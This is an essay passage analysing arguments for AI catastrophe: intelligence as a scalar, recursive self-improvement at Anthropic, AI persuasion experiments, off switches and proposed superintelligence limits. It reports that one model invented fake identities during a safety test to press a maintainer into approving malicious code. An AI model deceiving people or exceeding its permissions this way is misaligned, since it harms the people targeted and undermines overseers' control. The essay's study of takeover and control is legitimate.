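Other researchers put much more weight on culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children a large set of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of learning from others. Even adult humans can be helpless without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in a part of the Australian desert where Aboriginal people lived well. They had eaten a local fern without knowing how to prepare it properly.

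A simple model shows how a small advantage in learning could have large effects. Suppose that each generation learns a fraction f of what the previous one knew and adds n new discoveries. Its knowledge eventually settles at n/(1 − f). If f is 0.5, that is twice what one generation can discover alone. If f is 0.9, it is ten times as much, and if f is 0.99, it is a hundred times. If f is 1, so that nothing is lost, knowledge grows without limit. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99 would look small in a test of one individual, but after many generations, a species with the higher f would know about ten times as much as one with the lower f.

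Darwin and his critics could therefore both be partly right. Language may have made people only somewhat better at learning from each other, or it may have required a new ability of the sort Penn and colleagues describe. Either way, brains alone did not give people control over what happens to gorillas. Our species is about 300,000 years old and spent most of that time as scattered bands of foragers. Farming, writing and guns came in the last 12,000 years or so, with no great change in the brain.

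This should make us cautious about assuming that more intelligence brings more power. Davis points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable jump in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but elephants have no control over mice.

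We also don't know whether a machine could gain as much from culture as our ancestors did. Language models learn from our writing, so they begin with the knowledge that people have accumulated and can't gain that advantage a second time. But people die, and their children need about twenty years to learn part of what they knew. When one copy of a program learns a skill, its owners can transfer the skill to every other copy without loss. In the terms of the model, f could be close to 1 with no delay between generations. This may be another threshold, though we can't infer from the history of apes how much difference it would make.

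### Sudden abilities in language models

For a time, language models seemed to provide more direct evidence of thresholds. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, could hardly add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose steeply in larger versions. The researchers could not have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the small models' results.

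Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a correct answer has ten parts and the model gets each part right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
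| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The values in the left-hand column rise fairly evenly, while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to have emergent abilities just by scoring them strictly enough.

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

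Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden jump in a score need not mean that the model itself changed suddenly. But sometimes an all-or-nothing score is the right measure. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, and a proof with one false step does not establish its result. A smooth improvement in reliability can therefore quickly turn a useless tool into a very useful one. In 2024, dynomight considered language models toys for research mathematics. By early 2026 he was astonished by them, although the length of the tasks AI systems could complete had been rising fairly steadily for years.

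How quickly a machine reaches such a point also depends on how its makers improve it. In another comment on Aaronson's debate with Pinker, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that making a model ten times bigger usually makes it somewhat better, not ten times better. At the time, training costs rose roughly with the square of a model's size, so a model a hundred times bigger would have cost ten thousand times as much to train. He therefore expected progress from size alone to be less abrupt than progress from new ideas.

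### When people can no longer compete

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept much of the criticism of the word "intelligence". *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" and links to Davis's review as an example of the criticism. They also grant that a more intelligent machine may not be correspondingly more powerful, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they say a gap could still open between machines and us like the "clear and qualitative gap" between us and chimpanzees, which exists even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

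This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a gap requires a single scale. It is less convincing as a reason to expect a gap of the same kind, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain what they mean by "qualitative". People can read AI systems' plans, check their proofs and decide how to train them, at least for now, whereas a chimpanzee can't do any of these things to us.

Some critics argue that a superintelligence would think in the ways people already do, only with better equipment. It would be faster, have more memory, never get tired, and share what it learned with thousands of copies of itself. In one version of the argument, there are exactly eight basic ways for a mind to deal with a difficulty, people already use all of them, and nothing could discover a ninth. On this view, an AI disaster would come from familiar kinds of failure happening faster and on a larger scale, and engineers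 could study those failures in advance.

The advice to study familiar failures is sensible, but a complete list of basic operations does not limit what a mind can do with them. Engineers can build the circuits of any digital computer from a single kind of logic gate, so a pocket calculator and a supercomputer can share all their basic operations. A mind is also difficult to separate from its equipment. If extra memory and more brain cells are only equipment, people could be described as chimpanzees with better equipment, but that description would not improve the chimpanzees' situation.

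Competition depends on relative performance, so a small lead can be enough if there are many contests. Suppose a machine has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests against the best people. It would win a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests more than 99.9% of the time. A person might win any particular negotiation or lawsuit, but a company that relied on people for all of them would almost certainly fall behind one that used the machine.

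Engines largely replaced horses, although the difference between them was one of degree. Both did the same work, and engineers measured engines in horsepower. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Engines only had to pull more for less money to replace horses, which required no new kind of ability. The comparison with people is imperfect because people, unlike horses, own property and make laws, and could decide to keep some work for themselves.

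Aaronson thinks that our relation to machines would change even if each one had only a narrow goal and nobody came to harm. Machines have long outperformed people at lifting and arithmetic without threatening our sense of purpose. He expects this to change if they also become better than us at everything that shows our creativity. People could still paint and prove theorems, but only as a hobby, in what he calls "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". Barak was less sure that this would change how people see themselves. He remarked that most people have never heard of Terence Tao, and that their self-worth doesn't depend on whether a machine can beat him at mathematics.

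Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, rejects the idea that mathematicians are in a race with machines. He argues that most theorems have no practical use and matter only because people care about them. Even machines that can prove theorems can't decide what matters to us, so mathematicians are entitled to change what they value when proofs become easy to produce. He also wants many people to keep learning mathematics so that humans can stay in charge of the machines, which they couldn't do if everyone blindly accepted the machines' output.

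This works well for activities in which people set the standard of success. It is why chess players still have an audience, even though Stockfish would beat all of them. It doesn't work where the result depends on something outside us. A country that has lost territory in a war can't get it back by valuing the loss differently.

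## What the arguments for catastrophe need

People who fear superintelligence think we could completely lose control of our future to machines. Their case combines an argument about self-improvement with one about power. The first is that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, they will build better AI systems, which will be better at AI research in turn, and before long there will be a system far beyond us. The second is that a system that far beyond us could achieve its goals, and people could not stop it.

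Both arguments are easiest to state in terms of a single quantity called intelligence, which increases in the first argument and determines who wins in the second. If no such quantity exists, each step has to be argued from a system's profile of abilities instead, which works much better for some steps than for others.

### Bostrom's growth equation

In the equation that Fodor criticised, I is a system's intelligence, O is the design effort, which Bostrom calls optimization power, and R is the difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance:

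dI/dt = O/R

Almost any future fits this equation, depending on how O and R change. In the table below, I starts at 1, time is in years and all the constants are 1.

| Who does the work, and how hard it is | Equation | I after 6 months | I after 11 months | I after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does it, and difficulty rises with the square of I | dI/dt = 1/I | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| People do it at a steady pace, and difficulty stays the same | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
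| AI does it, and difficulty stays the same | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| AI does it, and difficulty falls as I rises | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 12 | No value |

Growth is also linear if AI does all the work but the difficulty rises in proportion to I, because the extra effort and difficulty cancel. So self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion. But in the last row, I passes every finite number before the first year ends, which mathematicians call a singularity.

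One of the growth curves in Bostrom's book reaches a singularity after 18 months, but he didn't expect this to happen. In notes that MIRI quotes, he says that his equations are only for illustration and that improving the system would get harder as it approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. His point was that feedback will speed up progress more once AI does most of the work of improving AI. That is plausible, but much weaker than claiming that growth will be exponential.

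### Curves and dates

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, and another change of scale can remove even a singularity. For the last row of the table, a new score K = 1 − 1/I rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 0.5 after six months, 0.92 after eleven months and finally 1. K, I and the logarithm of I all rank systems in the same order. An ordinal scale provides only that order, so someone who has nothing else can't tell whether progress is steady, exponential or infinite.

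Changing the scale doesn't change dates, though. If AI matches the best human AI researcher in March and outperforms every research team in the world combined in June, the gap is three months on every scale. Bostrom likewise classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence by how long it takes. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People can use these categories if they can recognise when the transition starts and ends, without measuring how much capability increased in between.

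So the self-improvement argument needs only its claim about time, which is the one that matters for safety, and not its claims about the shape of the curve. A government with three months to react faces the same problem whether progress over those months follows a straight line or a curve.

### Davis's objection and Chalmers's version

In his 2014 review, Davis expected Bostrom to say that treating intelligence as a single quantity is a simplification. Davis answered that the argument "depends rather strongly on this idealization", and that without it there is less reason to expect AI to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

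One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a quick transition comes from Yudkowsky, who observed that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse. Davis called this true and important, but he denied that it follows that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to average man than from average man to Einstein. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, so the last step could be the slowest.

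Ability profiles let us check how quickly AI crosses the human range in each skill. In 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to play in human chess tournaments, at about the level of an ordinary amateur. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In mathematics, GPT-4 could do less than half of what a well-educated adult can do in 2023, and by October 2026 an AI model had found the faster method for the 3SUM problem that specialists had missed for decades. Crossing the human range took thirty years in chess and less than four in mathematics, partly because companies spent far more on language models than anyone ever spent on chess programs. Nobody could have predicted either figure from a line with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other.

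MIRI replies to Davis that the single quantity was never essential to the argument. It cites a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who doesn't mention intelligence at that point. Chalmers thinks that people can probably create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems can create even better programmers. He also thinks programming ability tends to go with various reasoning abilities, so he expects those to explode unless something gets in the way. MIRI finds this more plausible than Bostrom's version, and adds that one could divide programming further, for example into finding possible pieces of code and testing them.

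This is an improvement, because it is much easier to tell which of two systems programs better than to tell which is more intelligent. But a series of better and better programmers doesn't have to produce an explosion. Suppose the first system scores 1 on some test of programming, the next 1.5, the next 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every system is better than its maker, but none reaches 2. If matching the world's best programmers takes a score of 3, no system in the series will ever do it. Chalmers's argument therefore also depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly. Yudkowsky treats this as the central issue. He calls it the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind one gets by putting thought into the design of minds.

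MIRI divides the dispute into five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligence come from AI systems that improve themselves?
2. How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
3. Will the gains in that ability speed up, or will they keep stalling?
4. Will other abilities that matter more to us, such as strategy, improve as well?
5. How fast will all this happen?

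None of these requires a measure of intelligence. The fourth is the weakest point in Chalmers's version. Programming ability may correlate with reasoning ability across today's systems, but, as with the correlations between test scores, that doesn't show that raising one will raise the other.

### The betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined that somebody discovers a grand unified theory of betterness. This person could make everything better, including their own ability to make things better, and would soon be far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" summarizes countless separate improvements to engines, recipes, laws and so on, and no single discovery improves them all. Hanson thought that "intelligent" often means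 little more than "mentally better", and that we should expect improvements in intelligence to be just as scattered.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a single secret of intelligence that one project might stumble on. It is a weaker objection to the idea of feedback between many scattered improvements, because something like a betterness explosion has already happened. Better steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper. Cheaper coal made iron cheaper, and cheaper iron led to better engines. Hanson himself has estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era.

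His analogy does call into question whether one project would leave everybody else behind. Thousands of firms shared in the Industrial Revolution, and no inventor took over the world. If progress in AI also consists of many small improvements that companies copy, buy and rediscover, several companies may stay close to one another in capability. People would then face many very capable systems with different owners rather than a single dominant one. That may or may not be safer, but the danger would be different from the one in Bostrom's book.

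The size of each improvement therefore matters more than whether the improvements share an underlying principle. One change that made a system ten times as useful for AI research could put its owner far ahead. A thousand 0.25% improvements would make it about twelve times as useful (1.0025^1000), but competitors would have time to find many of them too.

### Is the loop running at Anthropic?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a simpler version of the estimate,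 that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR's team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and guessed that the main reason was AI's help with the research.

This evidence about self-improvement can be stated without mentioning intelligence, but it depends on a scale. The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and "twice as fast" compares differences between scores. If an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, someone who thinks a point near the top is worth half as much as a point near the bottom will see no acceleration. Epoch's formula gives the points some meaning, because a gain of a given size multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The estimate therefore concerns success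 on tests. It requires more than a ranking of models, but it doesn't assume that the tests measure intelligence.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

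Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

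How much work people get done is a different kind of evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code per day has a unit and a true zero, so "eight times as much" has a definite meaning. Kwa assumed that a line of the new code is as good as a line of the old, and that the same job takes no more lines than before. Under these assumptions, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The assumptions are strong, since AI may write code that people would have written more briefly or not at all.

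Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. She uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from methods, so they must improve three times as fast.

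Researchers find better methods by thinking and by running experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Her own range is four to nine times, but she raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

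She warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A compounding speed-up could produce something like this. Suppose that two years' worth of progress at the old pace now takes a year, the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three months, and so on. Any number of these steps would fit into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24 months. This is the singularity from Bostrom's equation in another form. It requires the same speed-up at every step, including steps that nobody has taken. Also, "a year of progress at the old pace" is a clear unit only for the past. Nobody knows what researchers would achieve in 2030 without AI's help, so nobody can say what two more years of that progress would include.

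Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a financial feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better models. Excluding Google's Gemini, revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when Todd wrote. This loop can be measured in money, and it is limited by the size of the world economy, though a great deal could happen before AI companies reach that limit.

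More basically, well-specified tasks may not be the ones that matter. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they gave AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If AI research needs both kinds of work, slow progress on open-ended work could limit how fast the loop runs. The evidence may also get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

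### From ability to power

Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power, which was the point of his comparison between an elephant and a mouse.

MIRI answers that the advantages Bostrom describes are much larger than any difference between the two animals. The speed of light is more than a million times the speed of a nerve signal. If a group of AI scientists could interpret evidence and assess ideas a million times as fast as people, they would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI compares this with sending someone back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. They might well become the richest and most powerful person of the age.

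This reply to the elephant relies on speed, which can be measured without a scale of intelligence. But the comparison with a time traveller is too generous, because the traveller arrives with the technology already made, whereas the AI scientists would start with only their thoughts and have to build everything. Pinker's point that knowledge often depends on experiments also applies here. If thinking takes up 90% of a project and waiting for machines, crops or patients takes up the rest, even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only ten times faster, not a million. MIRI accepts part of this argument, granting that if a discovery required a giant particle accelerator, building it might matter more than thinking speed, and people could keep watch more easily.

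Bostrom's discussion of power doesn't depend on a single quantity either. He considers abilities one by one, from hacking to economic productivity, and each could give a machine influence for a different reason. An elephant has none of these abilities. Davis's question is therefore a good one if we know only that a machine is "more intelligent", but it is less troubling if we also know that the machine can break into banks.

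In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed talking about capability and power instead of intelligence. By power they meant the ability to change one's surroundings. They argued that modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but that knowledge and tools have made them powerful enough to alter the climate. In their view, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They also saw no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people with the help of AI.

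Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They see two steps between that growth and a disaster, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by having an AI's owner give it only the access it needs for its job, monitor what it does, and install devices that shut it down when it behaves strangely. Davis made similar suggestions in 2014. He wanted ordinary, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and an off switch that the AI could neither find nor block.

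The argument is clearer when capability is separated from power. The same model is far more dangerous with a company's passwords than without them, though its abilities haven't changed. But some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is good at hacking can obtain passwords, and one that is good at persuasion can persuade people to share them. As Bot Mutiny notes, Anthropic has said that its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence that this caused harm. An off switch works only if people know when to use it and the program isn't running anywhere else.

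People also give AI power voluntarily, because an AI with access to email, money and code is more useful than one without. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will discourage this if the AI is unreliable, since poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. That seems right when the owner notices the mistakes and loses money from them. Market forces give less protection against a system that works well for years and then fails badly, or one whose mistakes harm other people instead of the owner.

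### Three limits on human performance

How much a machine could gain over us also depends on how much room there is above human performance. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Kapoor, separates three kinds of limit. The examples are his:

- Computational limits, as in chess. People can't calculate enough moves in the time available, and a faster machine can.
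- Intrinsic limits, as in writing. There may be only so much better that an essay can get, however clever the writer is.
- Knowledge limits, as in medical research. Nobody knows yet whether a drug works, and finding out takes trials.

His thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". If so, machines will overtake us by a wide margin only in the minority of tasks where our limited ability to calculate holds us back. This is the opposite of the claim that there is no ceiling nearby, but it is made one task at a time, as such claims should be. It allows for abilities that vary widely between tasks and needs no overall measure of ability.

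Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought human performance at both tasks was already close to the limit.

### Persuasion

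Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points participants' ratings shifted, compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

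| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's extra shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As part of their coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

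The researchers then made the AI write about as much as a debater, at about the same speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

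So persuasion by text turned out to be a little like chess. As far as this test can show, the AI was no better with words than the debaters, but it could produce more material in the same time. The result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that speed is irrelevant in most areas and that people were close to the limit in persuasion.

It doesn't refute their exact prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests. In another of the experiments, the AI or a professional canvasser asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed similar tests with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Persuading a stranger to give 21 pence more to charity is very different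 from persuading an engineer to release a dangerous system. The experiments also didn't include a group of people with AI help during the conversation, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most.

The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers could reach again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

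Outside an experiment, an AI that can win an argument still needs people who will argue with it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants had chosen to take part, and that it would be hard to get people to chat for that long outside a paid survey. Messaging services may also keep an AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade. These obstacles limit the AI's power but not its ability, since it would argue just as well if it could reach them.

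The average shift in opinion may be the wrong measure for the argument about catastrophe. A machine could get a password by persuading one person out of thousands, even if that person changed their mind the next day, whereas to influence an election it would need to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until they voted.

### Forecasting

The other prediction, about political events, depends on how much of the future is really a matter of chance. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

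p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Even a perfect forecaster can't remove the error that comes from chance. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. If the best human forecasters are usually that close, a machine could barely improve on their forecasts.

But "the true probability" depends on what one can find out. A candidate who seems to have a 70% chance of winning based on opinion polls might seem to have a 95% chance to someone who had interviewed every voter. A human forecaster's average score can't show whether the remaining error comes from chance or ignorance. In weather forecasting, much of it was ignorance. Since about 1980, satellites, better models and faster computers have extended the range of useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade. Weather forecasting also has a limit, probably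 around two weeks, but that is well beyond what people could do unaided.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares people and language models on questions about future events, reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead. A straight-line projection showed the models matching them in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not pull meaningfully ahead, so a tie would be consistent with their prediction, but a clear lead over teams of good forecasters using ordinary software would contradict it.

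### What bottlenecks protect against

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis. With Rishi Bommasani, they now call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society is transformed. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but they also think existing institutions should change. They want much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the AI harms it fails to prevent.

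Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Believers in superintelligence expect it to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and critics answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the critics but think the discussion should start there, because people could also make trials faster. Radiology shows how slowly AI's abilities can change a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this forecast doesn't rest on any identified task at which radiologists outperform AI.

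These are good reasons to doubt that more ability will quickly transform medicine. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a hostile or badly directed machine could do great harm, because many bottlenecks are rules. A company has to wait for approval to sell a drug, but someone releasing a virus or breaking into a power company doesn't. Hospitals adopt new software slowly because they worry about mistakes, which a criminal may not care about. Physical bottlenecks still apply to people who break the law, since a weapons factory takes time to build either way. Anyone who cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt catastrophe therefore has to show which ones would slow down somebody who ignores the rules.

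### The arguments with ability profiles alone

Most of the premises survive if "intelligence" goes, though several need new wording and two need to go with it.

| Premise | Does it need a single quantity? | What it needs instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do most AI research | No | A record of which research tasks AI can do without people |
| Each generation of AI will speed up the next | No | Shorter times between recognisable milestones |
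| Machine intelligence will grow exponentially | Yes | Nothing; the claim about time can replace it |
| Gains in AI research will spread to other abilities | No | Evidence that improving one ability improves others, or that companies will pay for each |
| The result will exceed us in virtually every field | No | Better performance in each field on a list |
| It will stand to us as we stand to mice | Yes, if this means a distance on a scale | Particular things that it can do and we can't prevent |
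| Superior ability will bring control | No | Abilities that bring access, money or weapons, and too little resistance from people |
| It will use that control against us | No | Evidence about its goals |

The premises about spreading abilities and about goals can look inconsistent. The self-improvement argument assumes that skill at AI research will bring other skills, such as hacking and persuasion, while the fear of bad goals assumes that it won't bring good behaviour. In a version of this objection, Davis argued that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, so a machine with that skill would understand morality, and it should then be easy to make the machine follow it. He suggested choosing some admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

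MIRI replied that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. If so, the two premises don't conflict, because one concerns abilities and the other motivation. But evidence that abilities rise together can't show what goals a machine will have, and the argument about power needs a separate reason to expect dangerous ones.

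MIRI's further worry depends on abilities developing unevenly. It thinks AI could become very good at AI research while still bad at vision, for example, and then solve vision for us. People couldn't hand over the problem of safe goals in the same way, because to trust the machine's answer, they would already need a machine they could trust. Uneven development makes this danger worse, because the ability to improve AI could arrive first.

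With the new wording, the case for catastrophe no longer needs a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A system that was superb at AI research, hacking, making money and persuading people could be a threat even if it was worse than us at fiction, vision and most other things. People who expect AI to stay uneven would have to explain why one of the dangerous abilities will lag, or how we could exploit a weakness in some other ability before it was too late. Wang and colleagues found such a weakness in the Go program KataGo, but they could practise against a frozen copy and lose as many games as they needed to.

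## Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed humans

Some AI developers now say that machines should not get too far ahead of people. A rule limiting this would require a way to measure how far ahead they are. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

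The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where this limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

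Their reason is that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If so, the size of the gap between AI and humans is dangerous in itself. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and might require something like a global surveillance regime.

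In a short comment with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that rises whenever a company meets a condition is not a permanent ceiling, but it could still stop a company that failed to meet the condition. Nobody can tell how strict the limit would be until someone writes the condition down.

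### Perplexity

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

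A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

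The same number also measures how far the model could compress the text. Recording a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The three words take six bits, an average of two each, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Predicting text well can require many abilities. Predicting the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact, completing "17 × 24 =" requires arithmetic, and understanding chess helps in predicting the next move in a chess column. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it keeps out of their training data. Predicting the next line of a program often requires working out what the earlier lines do. A model that improves at any of these things will predict the relevant text better, so its loss should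 fall.

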